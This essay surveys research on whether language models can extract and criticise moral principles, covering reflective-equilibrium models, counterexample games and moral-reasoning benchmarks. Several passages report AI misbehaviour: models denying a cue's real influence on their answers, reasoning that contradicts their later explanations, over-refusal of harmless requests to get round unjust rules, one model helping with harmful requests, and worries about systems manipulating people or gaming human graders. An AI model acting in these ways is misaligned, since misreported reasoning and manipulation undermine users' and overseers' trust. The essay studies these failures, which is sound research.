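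Yu and colleagues also added each direction to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily with the amount added. This is stronger evidence than the Reddit posts, because it shows that the direction affects the model's answers. They also split some directions into narrower features, such as separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress within care.

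They go further than the evidence when they take the results as support for the view that morality has several distinct parts and is not all about harm. They chose scenarios from five categories and built a direction for each, so it is not surprising that they found five. The same method might well find five sporting directions if the scenarios were about five sports. Identifying a category also doesn't supply a principle. Even if a model represents that a story concerns authority, that doesn't settle whether disobedience in the story is wrong, or how much loyalty would excuse it.

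The location of such information also varies between models. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found the clearest signs of which ethical theory a model was drawing on in layer 63 of 81 in a Llama model and layer 17 of 81 in a Qwen model. Models that differ this much internally cannot all be a close guide to how a human mind is organized.

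### A procedure for extracting a principle

A model could still help to find principles if people made the final judgment on them. To count as extraction, the procedure should end with a rule that is short enough to read and predicts the verdicts of people who did not help produce it. An investigator might want to know how much three features count against an act that saves several lives: the harm is a means of saving them, the agent touches the victim, and the victim would otherwise have survived.

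1. *Cross the features.* Three yes-or-no features make eight combinations. Write each combination in 50 settings, such as ships, farms and laboratories, to get 400 stories. Each feature then has 200 pairs of stories that differ in nothing else. Because the pairs cover every combination of the other two features, they also show whether contact counts for more when the victim is a means, which guards against the additive fallacy.
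2. *Check the stories.* A language model can draft them, but people should confirm that each contains the intended features and no others. In Nie and colleagues' study, a model identified the moral factors in a story correctly only 71 per cent of the time.
3. *Question the model.* Ask about every story several times, both as "Is this permissible?" and as "Is this wrong?", and average the answers.
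4. *Fit a readable rule.* Use 40 of the settings. The result might be that acceptance is 75 per cent, minus 10 points if the harm is a means and minus 20 if there is contact, while the third feature makes no difference. Large gaps between the rule and the model's averages suggest a missing feature, as in scientific regret minimization.
5. *Test the rule on people.* Take the 80 stories in the other ten settings and ask 25 people about each, with one story per person so that order cannot matter. With 2,000 answers, chance would typically shift the estimated weight of a feature by only about two points.

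The rule in step 4 comes from the invented table at the start of this section. It would perfectly predict the model's answers in the ten new settings, so the investigator could not tell from them that anything was wrong. People's answers would show the error, since people weight means at 20 and contact at 10. The investigator could then correct the rule, but would need another set of stories and people to test the correction.

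Comparing how well the rule and the model predict people's verdicts also helps. If the model predicts them much better, its predictions reflect something that the rule leaves out. If the two predict equally well, the rule has captured whatever was useful in the model, and later users can use the rule alone.

Parts of this already exist. In 2024, Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues used a fixed procedure to generate moral dilemmas for testing both people and models. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević argue in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions* (2024) that online surveys give some insight but only well-designed experiments yield stable responses. They define an intuition as a moral judgement that is both automatic and confident, so an investigator using this definition should record how quickly and confidently people answer. That would take longer than recording a simple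 yes or no, but it is feasible with 80 stories instead of 400.

### What can mislead the investigator

The final test on people eliminates most bad rules, but several things make the model less likely to suggest a good one.

Language models learn from text that almost certainly includes discussions of Foot, Thomson and the doctrine of double effect. A model asked about the footbridge may reproduce what philosophers have written about it. Its verdict would then match most people's, but we would learn nothing new about the principle behind theirs. The model might also give double effect as the reason because that is the reason in the texts. New settings reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a model may recognise a footbridge case even when it takes place on a ship.

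Companies also train their models to give answers that people approve of, and this can change the models' moral verdicts. Nie and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5. The later one, which had been trained on human feedback, agreed with people more often about causes (41 per cent against 38) and less often about moral permissibility (20 per cent against 32). One explanation they suggest for such differences is that people often save themselves but prefer others to be altruistic, so a model trained on people's approval may learn the standard they apply to others. If a company publishes versions of a model from before and after this training, an investigator could ask both the same questions. A weight that appears only in the later version is more likely to come from the training than from the way people ordinarily talk about right and wrong.

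Asking a model for its principle is also unreliable. Cushman and colleagues found that people often could not state the principle their own verdicts followed, and models' explanations have the same problem. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models more than 600 trolley problems. The reasoning models wrote before answering tended to appeal to duties, while the explanations they gave afterwards appealed more to consequences, so at least one account is incomplete. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted models' justifications by Kohlberg's stages of moral development and found almost the same mixture of stages in six very different dilemmas. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices.

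Huang and colleagues found that models changed from one ethical theory to another at more than half of the steps in their reasoning, and kept to a single theory in only 16 to 18 per cent of cases. Another model had scored each step by dividing 100 points among five theories. The leading theory most often got only about 35, so a fairly small change could count as a switch, and the reasoning is less chaotic than these figures make it sound. Still, the results suggest that the written reasoning seldom applies one principle from start to finish.

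Blandfort and colleagues asked models directly whether a cue had affected them. Among trials in which a cue had a significant reverse effect, the models identified the cue but denied its influence 78 per cent of the time. Many of these denials could be correct, because a cue that raises the rate of a choice from 50 to 65 per cent may be responsible for as few as 15 of every 65 such choices. But they cannot all be correct, and the model's answer does not show which ones are. In a small set of such trials, a DeepSeek model admitted the influence 92 per cent of the time. The safe course in extracting principles is to treat a model's explanation as another candidate rule and test it like the others.

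### Algorithmic moral grammars

The John Templeton Foundation describes a project that would compare a language model with people rather than use it as a substitute for them. Its researchers aim to describe the moral reasoning of both people and AI systems as *algorithmic moral grammars*, which are formal, readable models of how someone gets from a situation to a choice. They would fit the same kind of grammar to people's choices and to a language model's choices, then look for differences so that developers know what to correct.

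The researchers plan to collect spoken journals, questionnaires about values, and decisions in hundreds of complex dilemmas from each participant. They annotate the dilemmas with the features that distinguish one moral algorithm from another. One of their methods, *Bayesian program learning*, searches for programs that could have produced a set of choices and favours those that are simple and accurate. For the invented people in the table above, such a program might start with a willingness to save the greater number, then subtract something for contact and twice as much for harming someone as a means.

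Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Reverse-Engineering the Moral Mind* describes an earlier project with a related aim. Joshua Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the project from 2018 to 2021, with Max Kleiman-Weiner and Sydney Levine. It also tried to use tools from computer science to explain how people learn moral knowledge quickly and apply it to new situations.

With hundreds of decisions from each person, the researchers could model individuals separately and find rules that are hidden by the averages in the Moral Machine data. The journals might also reveal considerations that the designers had not thought of, though the dilemmas still contain only the features someone chose to annotate. The harder problem is that several programs may fit one person's choices equally well. A program that penalises contact and one that penalises visible distress will agree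 on most dilemmas. If the researchers compare a person with an AI system on those dilemmas alone, they could assign both the same grammar even though the two would judge the next case differently.

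## Machines as critics of moral principles

Even a rule that predicts people's verdicts well needs criticism. When the rule conflicts with a verdict, a critic has to decide which to give up. A critic who keeps every verdict will accumulate exceptions, as philosophers did in the trolley literature. Keeping the simplest principle may mean giving up convictions that there was no good reason to doubt, and revising everything freely may produce a neat theory that no longer answers the original question.

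Reflective equilibrium is meant to balance these risks. Beisbart and colleagues turned the method into a formal model that a computer can run, so they had to decide how much weight to give each risk.

### A score for reflective equilibrium

The formal model starts with a fixed list of N sentences about a topic and a record of which sentences imply or contradict which others. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept or reject. A *theory* is a consistent set of principles taken from the same list. Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

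Z = w₁A + w₂S + w₃F

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, and each of the other terms is at most 1.

- *Account*, A = 1 − (a/N)², measures how well the theory matches the current commitments. The penalty a is 1 point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the person has no view on.
- *Systematicity*, S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², rewards theories that imply a lot from a little. The theory has p principles and implies c sentences, including the principles themselves.
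- *Faithfulness*, F = 1 − (f/N)², falls as the person drops or reverses starting commitments. The number dropped or reversed is f.

The program picks the theory that scores highest given the current commitments, then picks the commitments that score highest given that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes.

Beisbart and colleagues tried this on seven abstract sentences. The trolley sentences below illustrate the same pattern of implications. The *means principle* holds that killing is permissible if and only if it saves more lives than it takes and does not use the victim as a means. The *numbers principle* holds that any act that saves more lives than it takes is permissible.

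| Sentence | Means principle | Numbers principle | Person's starting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The means principle is true | implies | denies | none |
| The numbers principle is true | denies | implies | accepts |
| It is wrong to kill one patient for organs to save one other | implies | neither | accepts |
| It is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five | implies | denies | accepts |
| It is permissible to turn a trolley from five people to one | implies | implies | accepts |
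| It is permissible to kill one patient for organs to save five | denies | implies | none |
| It is permissible to lie to save a life | neither | implies | none |

This person's views are inconsistent, because the numbers principle permits pushing the man. The first step is to choose a theory. Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, which give these scores:

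| Theory | Penalty a | Account | Systematicity | Score Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means principle | 1.6 | 0.948 | 1 | 0.982 |
| Numbers principle, plus the verdict on killing one to save one | 1.9 | 0.926 | 0.980 | 0.963 |
| Numbers principle | 2.9 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.940 |
| The three verdicts as separate principles | 1.0 | 0.980 | 0.750 | 0.855 |

The means principle scores best. Its penalty is 1 point for contradicting the numbers principle and 0.3 for each of two implications on which the person has no view yet. In the second step, the person changes their commitments to match the theory. They reject the numbers principle, accept the means principle, and conclude that the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. Account rises to 1, faithfulness falls to 0.980, and the total rises to 0.998. Another round changes neither the theory nor the commitments.

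The result depends on the weights. If account has a weight of 0.10 and faithfulness 0.35, the program still chooses the means principle, but the person now loses more by giving up the numbers principle than by keeping it, so they accept both even though the two contradict each other. Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, but Beisbart and colleagues point out that whether it is depends on the weights.

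### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments. In 95 per cent of them, the process reached the highest score possible from that starting point. About 71 per cent of all runs ended in what they call a full equilibrium, where the theory implies every commitment and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, using four fixed starting points, the figures were 88 and 57 per cent.

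One of those starting points has two best outcomes. In the trolley version, the person accepts all five verdicts in the table and has no view on either principle. Neither principle implies all five verdicts, and the two score equally well. The program therefore chooses at random, so two people with identical starting views and weights can end up with opposite principles. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the program chose the numbers principle. The person's original verdicts were consistent, but for the sake of a simpler theory they dropped the one on killing one patient to save one other and reversed the one on the footbridge.

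Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the formal model and three variants over a much wider range of settings. The results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs. They also examined trivial outcomes, in which a person ends up with one commitment and a theory with one principle. These are a concern partly because the formula for systematicity gives any theory with one principle a perfect score of 1, however little it implies. In the example above, a theory consisting only of "it is wrong to push the man" would score 0.936 overall, almost as much as the numbers principle.

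The formal model shows that the method can be stated consistently, which some philosophers had doubted. It also makes disagreements easier to locate, since two people can check whether they differ in their starting commitments or in their weights. But the model cannot produce a new case or a principle that nobody has listed, and someone has to specify which claims imply which. Much of criticism consists of finding these cases, principles and implications, and language models might be able to help.

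### Finding counterexamples

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models play a game that philosophy students sometimes play. One player proposes a definition, another gives a counterexample, the first repairs the definition, and so on. The researchers used 20 everyday concepts, such as lying, cheating and forgiving, rather than moral principles. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the definition "a game is an activity done for fun" with the example of a stressed professional who does not enjoy playing poker. All five human raters (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) accepted this counterexample. They rejected one about neighbours who live two miles apart in the countryside, because two miles can count as close there.

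The human raters accepted 32 per cent of a sample of 60 counterexamples, while Opus, acting as judge, accepted 60 per cent. When Opus accepted a counterexample, a human rater rejected it 53 per cent of the time. A program that relied on Opus's judgement would therefore often change definitions that didn't need repair.

In games of 50 rounds between models from three companies, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. By Opus's ratings, the definitions stopped becoming more accurate after the second round, and the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 to 9 per cent. The models were told not to just list exceptions, but their definitions became more and more like lists. Letting them see the earlier rounds did not help.

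This looks like the overfitting that threatens the piecemeal method, but it happens much faster. It suggests using a language model for the first few counterexamples and having a person check each one. Any two of the human raters agreed on only 57 to 78 per cent of the sample, so they were not a firm standard either. Drucker and Mahowald also did not test how well people would do after 50 rounds.

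### Finding hidden premises

A critic should also notice when an argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 criticisms of positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and other fields where nobody can look up the right answer. They rated each criticism on several measures, including how central its target was to the position, how successfully it attacked that target, and whether its claims were true. They reason that people can agree more easily on the quality of an argument than on its conclusion. For example, a utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism may both think that the transplant case is a serious objection to the theory.

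One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises. Its example has two premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored the strength of this criticism at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. The moral assumption is in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral ones. Claude Opus 4 gave the same criticism 0.9. It seems to have based its score on the word "ought" rather than on what accepting each premise commits a person to.

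Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reached a conclusion without much reasoning. Examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes, though a model's built-in "thinking" mode usually did not improve its scores. More capable models generally did better. The scores measure agreement with Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the criticisms. A model could gain some of that agreement by recognising style, because the long criticisms that the researchers wrote were almost always strong, while those written by language models were disproportionately weak.

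Giving good reasons against a claim is harder than just opposing it. In *ArgBench* (2026), researchers rated replies by four fairly small language models to 50 arguments from an online debating forum. Models not trained for the task were slightly better at taking the opposite side than at supporting it with reasons. Someone testing a moral principle learns little from an objection without a reason.

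### Weighing considerations

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can bring several moral considerations together, using 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model then judged which criteria each answer met.

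The researchers focused on the reasoning that models write before they answer. On average, the 14 models in the main results met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48 per cent of those about explaining how conflicting considerations bear on each other. These averages are from the detailed results; the paper's text gives 77.5 and 41.5 per cent, a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.1 often recommended a "nuanced compromise" without saying what anyone should do.

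Part of the gap may arise because some criteria only forbid something, so even an empty answer would meet them. A model can avoid giving harmful advice by leaving it out, but it has to write something specific to show how two considerations interact.

The average score is also hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. Two groups arguing for opposite conclusions averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The similarity of the scores is good evidence that the criteria do not favour one conclusion. The low scores also show that a careful human answer can miss many of the criteria.

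In a separate test, models had to reason within a given moral theory. They scored about 65 per cent on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, and 57 to 58 per cent on Aristotle's virtue ethics and on David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain. A model may therefore raise the standard utilitarian and Kantian objections to a principle more reliably than it raises other objections.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked newer models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' criteria by weight, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72 per cent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify many considerations that they leave out of their answers. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the project's own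 instructions allowed. After they used language models to rewrite those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

The first result has practical value, since someone testing a principle can ask for a list of considerations. But a model with only three billion parameters covered 81 per cent. If such a weak model does nearly as well as the best ones, the test mostly measures whether a long list mentions the usual topics. The higher scores after rewriting have a similar weakness, because broader criteria are easier to meet. Two small models both passed 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria that rewarded a good point.

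Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that only the models or only the philosophers listed, and found more than twice as many from the models. Much of the difference was advice about framing a dilemma or connecting reasoning to a conclusion. The philosophers listed slightly more points about consequences that the other side had missed, particularly effects on careers and institutions. A critic of a principle needs specific points like these more than general advice to be balanced.

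### What philosophers report

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls starting work on AI and moral skill in 2019, when the systems were so poor that the project seemed hopeless. Lazar writes that a reader who now gives one of the best models a favourite thought experiment or a personal dilemma will almost certainly get a more sophisticated answer than most people would give. Lazar considers moral reasoning about single cases described in words "either solved or solvable".

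In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog rates current models a little lower, below doctoral students and professional philosophers but above most undergraduates. The raters in the counterexample game noticed that Opus quoted clauses from the definition and appealed to what psychologists and game theorists say, while the philosophers wrote remarks such as "classic!" or admitted that they were unsure. These impressions are compatible with the test results, since a fluent answer that covers the usual considerations can still misplace a premise.

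Lazar thinks the harder problem is coherence across cases. In one of Lazar's studies, researchers took 100 statements about outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most important, such as from saving ten people to saving ten thousand. Models then chose between each version and a fixed alternative 20 times. A coherent model should choose the statement at least as often when more is at stake. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, and a model trained only to predict text scored 10 per cent. With only 20 choices per comparison, some of the remaining failures could be due to chance. An incoherent model can still notice incoherence in others, as people often do, but nobody should treat its own verdicts as a standard.

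A study by Lazar and colleagues bears more directly on criticising principles. They asked models for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be obeyed. Grok helped almost regardless of the rule, even with harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing rules that deserved to be obeyed from those that didn't. Lazar blames the companies' training methods rather than a lack of ability. Whatever the cause, a model that defers to any rule it is given will be a poor critic of rules, even if it can list every consideration against them.

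The most recent models in these studies are well behind the best available. Models have since improved greatly at mathematics, where a computer can check each step. A solver can also find contradictions among exactly stated axioms. But models may not have improved as much at judging whether an objection to a moral principle is good, because that is much harder to check.

### Philosophy the way people do it

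That difficulty is central to a dispute over how far AI systems could go in philosophy. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that philosophy is largely a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. People form their moral views on a limited range of situations and then have to decide, for example, whether they may use pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend these views, but people may still want it done in their own way, even though they do not fully understand what that way is.

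If so, teaching an AI system to do ethics would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to reason as people would want them to, and worries more about whether they will do so. Ethics has no equivalent of the experiment that may eventually expose a physicist's mistake. Agreement among philosophers is no substitute, since they could all be wrong.

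Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of when the obvious remedy, asking people, fails. An AI system might be able to predict how people's answers will change with its description of a situation. For example, it can predict that they will judge turning a trolley more harshly if it mentions the footbridge case first. It has to present the cases in some order, and asking people which order is fair raises the same problem.

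Carlsmith does not think people must settle all of philosophy before building such systems. People can see without subtle reasoning that an AI system should not lie about its motives, and they get many philosophical questions wrong without disaster. Carlsmith suggests training systems on good examples of people applying a concept to a new case, and letting the systems try to reach reflective equilibrium under safe conditions to see where they end up. The second suggestion would resemble the simulations by Beisbart and colleagues, but with real moral views.

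One commenter on the essay objected that people disagree so much that a good deal of human philosophy must be wrong, so developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or reproduce the whole range of human views, mistakes included. The same commenter doubted that human ratings would stay reliable once a more capable system was trying to score well on them. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy to follow with that of whose values an AI system should serve, and leaves both open. That is fair in an essay about method, but developers still have to choose whose philosophy to follow.

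Another reader objected to building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, while noting that Carlsmith says only that philosophers "typically" work this way. The reader cites McMahan and Singer, who both reject the idea that mutual fit is what justifies a moral belief. The objection seems right, because if good philosophy means reaching reflective equilibrium, a system trained to do good philosophy could never conclude that the method is mistaken. It would also inherit the problems found in the simulations, such as giving up consistent verdicts because the weights favour simplicity. Developers can avoid this by treating reflective equilibrium as one method among several and comparing the results.

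### Ladders and checkable questions

Bentham's Bulldog, a guest writer for the research organisation Forethought, is more hopeful. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. They argue mainly by analogy with evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction, not for philosophy. People still know many things they cannot directly verify, for example that the universe did not begin five minutes ago, already looking old. Bentham's Bulldog reasons that if philosophical knowledge can arise as a by-product of evolution, deliberate training should produce more of it.

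A sceptic could accept the example about the universe and still doubt that people have comparable knowledge of contested moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog also says that philosophers now plausibly know average utilitarianism is false. This example is awkward because the participants studied by Caviola and colleagues gave considerable weight to average happiness.

One of the essay's proposals is that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on their conclusions, and that developers use the grades to train better systems. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan works only if each grader can recognise philosophy that is better than its own, in the way that many readers can admire Parfit's arguments without being able to produce them.

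The collection of rated criticisms by Cooper and colleagues could serve as the first rung of the ladder. But the counterexample game shows what can go wrong on the second, since Opus accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as the philosophers did. If graders with that habit train their successors, each generation may learn to produce objections that look good to the one before. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting conclusions on which separately trained systems converge. Convergence is good evidence only if the systems are independent, like Huemer's witnesses, and systems trained on much the same books are not. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the ladder might lead to an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian who are equally skilled and still disagree.

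The proposal that Bentham's Bulldog finds most promising comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways, which might include giving more weight to intuitions about cases or to simple theories. They would test the systems on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put moral questions to the one that did best. In effect, this would choose weights like those in the formal model of reflective equilibrium.

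Skill at questions with checkable answers may not carry over to moral questions, and the evidence is mixed. Chiu and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' moral reasoning scores and their scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, even after adjusting the moral scores for the length of the models' reasoning. Cooper and colleagues found that generally more capable models were also better judges of philosophical arguments. Their test is closer to what Shulman's plan requires, but neither result shows that the method that works best in physics also works best in ethics.

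Carlsmith's view raises a further difficulty. If the right way to extend a moral concept depends on human practice, an AI system cannot learn that practice by succeeding at physics. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a system should find it easier to discover what people would value after reflection than to discover independent moral truths, because facts about what people would value can in principle be verified. But these values may depend on where people start, how they weigh simplicity, and which case they read first, so a system would have to choose among these conditions before it could verify what people would value.

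Staying faithful to one's starting beliefs also matters more in ethics than in physics. A physicist can abandon them for an elegant theory because new observations will show if the theory is wrong. A contest on checkable questions might therefore favour systems that give faithfulness very little weight. In ethics, such a system could adopt an elegant theory that contradicts everything people believe, and the only evidence against the theory would be the moral judgments the system had already rejected.
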